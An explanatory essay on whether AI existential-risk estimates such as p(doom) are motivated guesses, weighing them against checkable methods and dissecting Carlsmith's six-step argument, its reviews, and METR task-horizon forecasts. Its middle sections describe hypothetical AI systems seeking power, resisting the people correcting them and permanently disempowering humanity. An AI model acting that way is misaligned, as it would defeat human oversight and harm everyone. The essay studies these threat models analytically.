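# AI existential-risk estimates as forecasts open to motivated judgment

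## The charge against AI risk estimates, and the terms it uses

Estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are the probabilities and dates that researchers, company executives and forecasters assign to AI killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Published probabilities range from near 0 to over 99%. People who take the higher figures seriously cite them when asking governments to prioritize the issue. Critics reply that the figures are opinions that nobody can check, and that many of the people who hold them belong to a small community with its own beliefs and interests.

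An idea's suspect origin does not settle whether the idea is sound. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed correlation and significance testing while they promoted eugenics, the selective breeding of humans. The techniques outlived that cause because they work regardless of what their users think of eugenics. Race science, which ranked human populations by supposed inherited worth, had some of the same patrons but did not survive scrutiny. Critics say AI risk estimates are opinion without method, which would make them more like race science than like correlation. The comparison is about how people arrive at a result and whether others can find the errors in it, not about the morals of anyone who worries about AI.

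The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the charge most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Like most arguments on this subject, theirs uses a few terms that sound more exact than they are.

### The terms

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If AI systems permanently took all power and a few million people lived on at their mercy, that would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity would survive.

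*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. CBS News quotes his full post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His p(doom) is unusually complete because he specifies both an event and a deadline.

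Many others omit the outcome, the deadline, or both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The deadline also varies. According to King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI kills us at any point in the future, and many people stretch the term to cover nuclear war and climate change. Two people can therefore expect the same future and give very different numbers. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will take power from humans, and nearly sure that it will let them live, could honestly answer 95% or 5%, depending on whether "doom" includes losing control.

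A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as "AI will do the work of a human researcher by 2035." It is separate from the probability of catastrophe, so a person can have a short timeline and a low p(doom), or the reverse.

A *scenario* is an account of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Axios describes one in which an AI system helps build much stronger versions of itself before humans can understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a stranger one, taken from the written reasons of forecasters in a large tournament. In it, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

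*Subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something, whether or not a model produced it. A doctor who judges, without calculating, that a patient is 70% likely to recover is giving one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain what such a number can hide. A player has seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. The probability of a star on the next roll is 1/3 if the player assumes the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, 1/6 if the player counts only the star already seen, and 4/6 if the player counts every face that could carry a star.

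All three answers are defensible because the roll is random and the player does not know half the die's faces. A single probability combines these two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn thinks the second kind dominates for AI catastrophe, so a listener who hears only "10%" cannot tell whether the speaker has strong evidence for a one-in-ten chance or hardly any evidence.

*Elicitation* is the procedure for asking people for a probability, including the wording, the format, the incentives and the method of pooling answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers with papers at leading venues. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute instead had AI experts and practised forecasters spend months trying to persuade one another. Hubinger posted his figure on X, with no elicitation behind it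 that anyone could inspect.

### How p(doom) became news

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)", on 25 May 2009, was in a comment that questioned the motives of people who predict doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had wondered on LessWrong, a forum devoted to clearer reasoning, whether the Earth might be a "failed" planet, by analogy with a failed state. A programmer called Tim Tyler replied that humanity's position looked rather good to him, and asked why people so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of doom of any kind, not just from AI. He guessed that people who announce the end of the world often have plans to save it, and that fear attracts attention.

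For years p(doom) remained shorthand among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* relays an account that gives Yudkowsky the credit for popularising it. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophe. In December of that year the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" that was sweeping Silicon Valley. Business Insider told its readers in the same month that a high p(doom) made a person a "doomer". The number had by then become a badge as well as a forecast. King passes on a half-remembered joke from social media, that anyone whose p(doom) is too low can no longer join the cuddle pile at effective altruist gatherings. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and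 many of its members give AI risk a high priority.)

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger publicly backed him, gave the figure of over 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than the sharpest human minds). Axios reported that many readers saw this as a public relations blunder, while others saw it as deliberate fear marketing some weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. It also noted that prominent people in AI had been giving similar numbers for years, which counts against the idea of a stunt timed for the offering.

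Two later accounts misreported the estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later moved his deadline to 2030. L'Express wrongly attributed the 10% to Coxon. These errors are small, but they show how easily a p(doom) is separated from the person who gave it and the period it covers, without which it means little.

By October, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. He suggested that people use it because making up a number is easier than keeping track of a complicated question. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay with a new preface as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argued that talk of p(doom) was driving public debate and policy attention to an unprecedented degree, even though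 the estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

### The argument in four premises

Critics seldom set the charge out step by step. Put together from its various versions, it runs as follows.

1. Claims of existential risk from AI rest mainly on judged probabilities, dates and scenarios.
2. The motives and shared beliefs of the people who do the judging have moved the numbers.
3. No feedback exists that would expose this and correct it.
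4. Numbers that come about in this way give no good reason to believe the claims.

A judged input is a number based on someone's opinion, not on measurement or proof. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the first premise by elimination. One way to convince a sceptic is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents. Human extinction through AI has no past cases, and they think the substitutes (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

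Another way is to derive the number from a model that both sides trust. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and estimate the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is based on an assumed number of computations for the human brain and the further assumption that a machine with human abilities would need roughly as many. Even if both assumptions were right, the model would help estimate when such a machine might arrive, but not whether people could control it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, as some of them acknowledge. Hinton, whose estimate of 10–20% is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

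The critics point to different motives and shared beliefs. Shendruk calls it a safe bet that somebody benefits when insiders warn of extinction, because the warnings draw public attention away from the harm AI does today and from who profits from it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the survey by Grace and colleagues was biased towards alarm, and noted that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, had received part of its money from groups that promote effective altruism. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that the estimates reflect a venture capital way of thinking. Venture capitalists fund ten fantastical plans because one might succeed, and on this account people from that world attach probabilities to extinction in the same spirit, with no framework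 for doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the charge does not depend on bad faith. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. People who already fear for humanity's survival may be more inclined to take up forecasting as a hobby. Each of these could raise the average estimate even if everyone answers sincerely. In the 2026 preface, Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

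Forecasters get much less feedback on extinction than on elections. If a group of them always leaned towards the incumbent, a few elections would reveal the bias. Forecasts of extinction often have deadlines decades away, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject relying on the people with the best records on other questions. They argue that AI catastrophe is too unlike anything in those records, and that the usual ways of grading forecasts barely penalize a tendency to overestimate the probability of very rare events.

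The critics disagree about how much the history of the numbers counts against their worth. Shendruk dismisses them entirely, calling a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and arguing that averaging many of them only turns many baseless numbers into one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they allow that companies may find it helpful, but they object when governments act on the results. In their view, a state that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and a number that its author cannot explain is not one.

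Any of these premises could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. Estimates might rest entirely on judgment yet come from people with nothing to gain and no group to please. A community might have inflated its estimates and still be corrected if enough of its shorter-range predictions could be checked. Lohn accepts the first premise but not the last. He agrees that experts on AI catastrophe are mostly offering their best guesses, with little empirical evidence behind them, but thinks these guesses may be the best evidence available. He proposes asking the experts two further questions: how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

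Even if all four premises hold, they support a narrower conclusion than the tone of some critics suggests. Showing that an estimate of a danger is worthless removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence against it. The charge also applies to low estimates, not just high ones. According to Axios, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and one of the best-known sceptics about AI doom, says that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but then says doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, which is also a judged input.

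## Methods that work whoever uses them, and judgments that depend on the judge

The charge depends on a distinction between results that are the same whoever produces them and results that vary with the person. A *separable method* is a procedure that meets three conditions. Its steps are public, so anyone can repeat them. An opponent who follows them gets the same result, even if it is unwelcome. Errors show up in later results, so a mistake cannot survive indefinitely just because everyone makes it.

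Astrology shows why the first two tests are not enough. Tables of planetary positions are public, and a sceptic who follows an astrologer's rulebook will cast the same horoscope as a believer. But astrologers do not drop a rule when predictions based on it fail.

### The correlation coefficient

The correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Galton studied the heights of parents and their children to learn what people inherit. Here are five invented father-and-son pairs, with each height compared to its group's average (172 cm for the fathers, 173 cm for the sons).

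| Father (cm) | Son (cm) | Father minus average | Son minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 171 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| 170 | 169 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| 172 | 175 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 174 | 173 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 176 | 177 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The products add up to 32. The squares of the fathers' differences add up to 40, and so do the squares of the sons'. The coefficient is the first sum divided by the square root of the other two multiplied together:

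r = 32 / √(40 × 40) = 0.8

A eugenicist who hopes height runs in families and an opponent who hopes it does not will both get 0.8. If one of them reports 0.9, the other can find the line with the mistake. The same sums can be used to predict a son's height. Each extra centimetre in a father's height goes with 32/40 = 0.8 cm in his son's, so a father of 180 cm should have a son of about 179.4 cm. If the heights of the next hundred sons are far from the predictions, everyone can see that the rule was wrong, or that five families were too few to base it on.

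The arithmetic settles almost none of the questions Galton wanted to use it for. Calculating *r* doesn't show whether tall fathers pass on their genes, the good food that made them tall, or both. Nor does it determine which five families to include or whether short people should have fewer children. Because those judgments are separate from the calculation, later statisticians could keep the procedure and drop the eugenics.

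### Morton's skulls

Race science as a whole did not survive scrutiny, but one part of it, Samuel George Morton's skull measurements, does surprisingly well on the three tests. Morton, a Philadelphia physician who died in 1851, collected nearly a thousand human skulls and measured the volume of the braincase as a proxy for brain size. For his book *Crania Americana* (1839) he filled the skulls with seed. He later decided that seed gave unreliable readings and switched to lead shot. He sorted the skulls into five races and reported an average for each, which in 1839 ranged from 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians" down to 78 for "Ethiopians", his term for Africans. Morton argued that the races had separate origins, and others used his work to defend slavery.

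In 1978 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias, and he repeated the accusation in his bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould compared Morton's averages from seed with his later averages from shot, but did not examine the skulls. Seed is light and compresses, so the person pouring it can pack in more or less, while shot leaves little room for that. Gould calculated that the switch to shot raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. He reasoned that if seed were merely inaccurate, all the averages should have risen by about the same amount. He suggested that Morton had unknowingly filled the African skulls lightly and packed the Caucasian ones tightly.

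In *The Mismeasure of Science*, Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011) remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. They found seven clear errors, where his shot measurement differed from theirs by more than 5.5%. The errors did not favour white skulls. The three skulls that Morton overestimated most were an Egyptian skull that he classed as "Negro", a Seminole skull and an African skull. Lewis and colleagues concluded that sound methods had kept Morton's prejudices out of his data.

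Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that remeasuring could not settle the matter, because Gould had already accepted the shot figures and his argument that the seed figures were wrong depended on them. They seem right about the remeasurement, but Lewis and colleagues also objected to the seed argument itself. The samples had changed by about half between the two rounds, and an assistant whose errors Morton later detected had made some of the seed measurements.

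Better evidence came from measurements that Morton had written by hand in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, identified these as lost seed readings and used them to compare seed with shot for 42 more skulls. On Gould's account, the African skulls should have gained most from the switch to shot, but they gained 1.9 cubic inches on average, against 3.4 for the Caucasian skulls. That comparison includes only five of the 29 African skulls Morton had measured with seed, so it doesn't prove he was fair. Mitchell also offers a likelier explanation for the gap Gould noticed. Gould had compared the seed average of all 29 African skulls with the shot average of only 18 of them, because Morton had apparently borrowed the rest and never measured them again.

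The shot measurements pass all three tests. Morton described what he did, people who reject his views on race got nearly the same volumes some 160 years later, and they could list his mistakes. The seed measurements do worse because they depended more on who poured the seed, and many of the readings are lost. Morton's published data also allowed others to find errors by Gould, who had praised him for publishing it. Gould recalculated Morton's 1839 average for Native Americans as 83.8 cubic inches, rather than 80. According to Lewis and colleagues, he got the higher figure by leaving out 34 of 144 skulls because they came from populations with fewer than four specimens, and even by that rule he was wrong to exclude six small skulls.

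Those four cubic inches would have moved Native Americans from fourth place in Morton's ranking to second. The whole change came from deciding which skulls to count, not from measuring any of them differently. Morton had assembled this "race" from about 28 populations, including Peruvians with small skulls and Iroquois with large ones. He had taken his five races from an earlier anatomist, and measuring skulls with lead shot could not show whether they were the right units. Lewis and colleagues note that human variation is mostly continuous, that most of it lies within populations, and that skull capacity seems to depend largely on climate.

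The interpretation was even less constrained. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published a similar study in 1836, filling 248 skulls with millet seed and weighing the seed. He never calculated averages by race, but Mitchell did so from his data, and Europeans came first at 39.6 ounces and Africans last at 37.2. Individual skulls ranged from about 25 to 54 ounces among the Africans and from about 28 to 57 among the Europeans. Tiedemann took this overlap as evidence that the races did not differ in intelligence, and he used his results to argue against slavery. Morton relied on the averages and overlooked the ranges, and neither man justified his choice.

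Two people with opposite politics therefore got much the same volumes and drew opposite conclusions from them. Lewis and colleagues present the case as an example of how the scientific method can protect results from a scientist's bias. That is fair for the volumes, but people cared about the conclusions.

### Twenty-nine answers from one dataset

Choosing between an average and a range is a judgment, and modern statistics requires many such choices. To find out how much these choices matter, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues in England, France, Germany and Spain, and their encounters with 3,147 referees. Two people who did not know the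 research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Their ratings correlated at 0.92, so even this judgment depended little on which of the two made it.

The teams' answers differed. Silberzahn and colleagues expressed them as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, so by that estimate the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one larger than chance alone would easily produce, and nine did not.

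The full range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) for the 2.93 estimate ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Without those two estimates, the range shrinks to 0.89–1.71. But some of the disagreement is harder to dismiss. One team got 1.02, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.03, and another got 1.48, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.84. The two intervals do not overlap, and the luck of the sample cannot explain the gap, because both teams used the same sample.

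The 29 teams differed in their statistical models and used 21 different sets of adjustments. Twenty teams adjusted for a player's position, perhaps because defenders foul more than strikers. Some adjusted for club and league. The analysts argued about this because the data recorded a player's club at the time of collection, not when he received each card. Teams with more statistical expertise agreed with one another no more than other teams did, and analyses that received high ratings from other analysts varied as much as the rest.

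Each of the 29 analyses passes the second test on its own, since an opponent who reruns it will get the same odds ratio. But if the opponent starts from the question and chooses how to analyze the data, the result may differ. Motive could influence those choices even when they all look reasonable. Silberzahn and colleagues had asked the team leaders in advance how likely they thought it was that referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly. The answers did not correlate significantly with the teams' later results (a correlation of 0.14, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.49), though with so few teams a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The leaders' beliefs at the end of the project did correlate with their results, which suggests that they adjusted their views to what they had found.

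A larger experiment seemed to show bias. Its organizers asked researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, then had 71 teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined the teams' 1,253 statistical models. They reported that pro-immigration teams tended to find more favourable effects than anti-immigration teams, and that five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

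Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of one variable effectively excluded four teams whose results went against the pattern. When those teams were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and that the effect was significant only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism and point out that their article had acknowledged its small sample.

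While that dispute continues, the experiment is weak evidence that ideology shapes results. But it is a good example of the third test working in a field that relies heavily on judgment, because Auspurg and Brüderl could rerun the analysis and identify the choices they think produced the effect.

### Weather forecasts

People trust some judgments that don't follow a public procedure. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain starts from computer models. She may then adjust their output for the local hills, or for an error she has seen in them before, and she might struggle to write down exactly how. A colleague with the same charts might say 60%. Her forecast therefore does poorly on the first two tests but very well on the third, because tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry.

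One day's weather is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, since rain is compatible with both a 70% and a 40% forecast, but a few hundred days are strong evidence. Suppose a television forecaster gets angry letters whenever rain catches people without umbrellas, so she says 30% on days that deserve 10%. If she does this 200 times, it will rain on about 20 of those days, when an accurate 30% would mean about 60. That gap is far too large to be bad luck, and anyone with a rain gauge and a list of her forecasts can detect it without knowing about the letters. She can also detect it herself and start saying 10%.

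Weather forecasters are the standard example of good *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When they say 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. People can therefore rely on a forecaster's predictions even if they know nothing about her reasoning or distrust her motives. But her record only supports trusting her about the same kind of event. Ten thousand rain forecasts would be little reason to believe her about an election. Building such a record also requires many outcomes that arrive soon, which forecasts of human extinction do not have.

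### Asteroids

An estimate of extinction risk can be more than opinion even when there are no past extinctions to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, whose risk can be estimated by extrapolating from small impacts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a century brings 1,000 impacts of at least one unit of energy, 100 of at least ten units and 10 of at least a hundred. Each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. If a global catastrophe takes 100 million units and the pattern holds that far, the expected number of such impacts per century is 1,000 divided by 100 million, or a chance of 1 in 100,000.

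The threshold comes from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can use data from nuclear weapons tests, along with a few assumptions, to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a prolonged period and cause agriculture to collapse worldwide.

This still involves judgment, because nobody has directly observed an impact anywhere near the threshold and someone has to decide how far to trust the pattern. If impacts beyond the largest recorded ones became only eight times rarer with each step, the chance in the example would be about 1 in 26,000, nearly four times as high. But a sceptic can say exactly which assumption she rejects and how much difference it makes, and researchers can find errors in the estimate before a catastrophe by checking the curve against new small impacts.

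Narayanan and Kapoor think the approach works for asteroid strikes only because they are purely physical events, while the main unknowns about AI are technological progress and how people will govern it. That seems right for the overall probability of catastrophe, though some of the claims behind it may be easier to check.

### Judging the steps, not the origin

Separability comes in degrees, and it applies to the steps of an argument more than to the argument as a whole. Anyone who multiplies the same three probabilities gets the same product, but if the probabilities are somebody's hunches, the product still depends on that person's judgment. A conclusion can only be as independent of its author as the least independent step it needs. Morton's conclusion depended on accurate skull volumes, but also on the assumption that a larger average skull made a people superior, which careful measurement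 of the volumes could not justify. A step that relies on someone's judgment can still be useful. If others have checked enough of that person's similar judgments against what happened, the record can justify trusting the step, as a reliable method would.

None of this justifies rejecting a claim solely because of its origin, a mistake called the *genetic fallacy*. Someone who said in 2010 that Morton's lead-shot measurements must be wrong because he was a racist would have committed this fallacy, and the remeasurement a year later would have proved them mistaken. Anyone with access to the skulls could fill them again, so the support for the measurements did not depend on Morton's character.

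A person's motives matter more when their word is the only support for a claim. If the only witness to a crash is the brother of one of the drivers, that is a good reason to rely less on his account, though it doesn't show that the account is false. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask about the motives of someone whose p(doom) rests on personal judgment and who has no relevant track record. But it would be a fallacy to use those motives to dismiss parts of the person's argument that others can check, such as a measurement of what an AI system can do. Whether a charge of motivated judgment is fair therefore depends on which parts of the case for AI risk are measurements and which are judgments.

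## What AI existential-risk claims rest on

The critics' first premise is that claims of existential risk from AI rest mainly on inputs that were judged rather than proved or measured. A proved input follows from stated assumptions, so anyone who accepts them has to accept it. A measured input comes from a test or count that other people can repeat. The premise is easiest to check in an argument whose author wrote down all his inputs.

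### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Because more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, a system with slightly wrong goals could have a reason to seize power and resist the people trying to correct it.

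He split the path to catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks |
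| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Developers do not directly control what a trained system aims at, though testing may catch many problems |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, though smaller incidents may serve as warnings |
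| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | The world might still recover after $1 trillion of damage, but its position would be dire |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this step much |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Multiplying the six probabilities is mathematically valid, but none of them was measured. Although the 65% draws on research into trends in AI, Carlsmith called it a subjective forecast and did not defend it in the report. For most of the other steps, he gave reasons that a reader can assess. For instance, he noted that countries have held back from human cloning and some uses of nuclear power, so they might also hold back from dangerous AI. But there is no rule for converting such reasons into a probability of 40% rather than 20% or 70%.

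The total is very sensitive to some of these choices. Changing both 40% inputs to 80% would raise it to 20.6%, and changing both to 10% would lower it to 0.3%. The technology's arrival date matters much less. Raising the 65% chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070 to 100% only increases the total to 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

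In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. He added the new total to the report without new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell what changed his mind. Doubling either of the 40% inputs would have been enough to raise the estimate that much.

Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the draft, and Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their responses. Most reviewers assigned probabilities to the same six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for the growth to full disempowerment, for an overall estimate of 0.00002%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave 75% and 95% for those two steps and an overall estimate of 65%, over three million times as high. The shared structure made it easy to see where they disagreed, but it did not bring their estimates closer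 together.

### Does multiplying many steps understate the risk?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. He was one of the reviewers who worried about the *multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* relays the complaint that people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and that they forget an event can come about by routes that skip some of the steps. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step pulls the total down, and even five steps at 90% each give only 59%.

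The statistician Nate Silver made the first of these errors in August 2015, when he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance that Trump would win it. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fourth should be much better than even.

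Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same complaint about the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-step version of the argument from the report's appendix. Carlsmith had given the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy.

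Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from a disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith about what happens once misaligned systems are in use, not from the number of steps. Soares expects abilities to arrive in jumps. He said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. On this view, an AI might go from harmless to able to kill everyone with little in between, which would leave people few useful warnings. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly convincing but doubted that technologies usually work this way. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

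Carlsmith had anticipated the complaint about steps. He replied that a single overall guess can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, and that some events really do require many conditions. He accepted that his 5% was a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, since one could occur without all six steps, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for that. His three-step version gave the same answer as his six-step version, but this is a weak test because he already knew the answer when he wrote the three-step version.

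Bentham's Bulldog, the pseudonymous blogger whom the essay criticizes, adds that the steps in the AI argument are less closely correlated than the stages of Trump's campaign were. This seems right for some of the steps. Strong commercial incentives to build an AI system are little evidence about whether people could contain it. But if misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, containment is probably going badly, which would make the next step much more likely.

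Everyone in this dispute accepts the rule for multiplying probabilities, but they disagree about how much each step should change one's view of the next, which is also a matter of judgment.

### How to average uncertain inputs

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, argues that the usual way of combining such estimates overstates the risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's. His questions set no deadline, left out catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose, and assumed that someone eventually builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). His results are therefore not directly comparable with the 5%.

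When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%. Multiplying the average answers to the individual steps gave 18.7%. He then tried a method that three other researchers had used to explain why we see no aliens. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer, possibly from a different respondent each time, and then multiplied the answers together. Bates ran this 5,000 times and treated each product as a world we might live in. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Their ordinary average was around 15%, but their geometric mean was 1.6%.

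To get the geometric mean of two numbers, you multiply them and take the square root. The result is much more sensitive to very low values than an ordinary average. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The ordinary average is about 20%, and the geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.4) = 0.02, or 2%. Someone betting on catastrophe without knowing which risk is the true one should use 20%, because there is an even chance that the risk is 40%. The 1.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Bates accepted that people could argue about whether it gave fair betting odds, but he put more weight on the claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

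That claim also has a problem, because the method combines one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 90%. Their own totals are 1% and 81%, so one of the two worlds has a risk below 10%. Mixing their answers adds two worlds at 9%, so three of the four worlds are now below 10%. The arithmetic mean falls from 41% to 25%, while the geometric mean stays at 9%. Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" when answers to different steps are correlated, and said that fixing this would need a better statistician.

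His main point holds in a weaker form. If people are very uncertain about a step, a single overall figure can hide a large chance that the risk is tiny and a small chance that it is enormous. But the answers from the same 42 respondents produced figures of 23%, 19%, 15% and 1.6%, so even a critic who accepted all their opinions would have to choose how to combine them.

### A measured task horizon and a judged timeline

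Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability draw more on measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the success rate to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that it can work for only an hour.

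In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Two months later it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A separable method should let people find and fix errors in this way. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

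A forecaster might now ask when a model's time horizon will reach a working month, about 167 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. On METR's January figures, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate the increase would take about 300 days. At 207 days per doubling, close to the average pace since 2019, it would take about 700. The arithmetic is proved and both rates are based on measurements, but the forecaster still has to judge whether the recent speed-up will last and whether the trend will continue beyond the range that METR can test.

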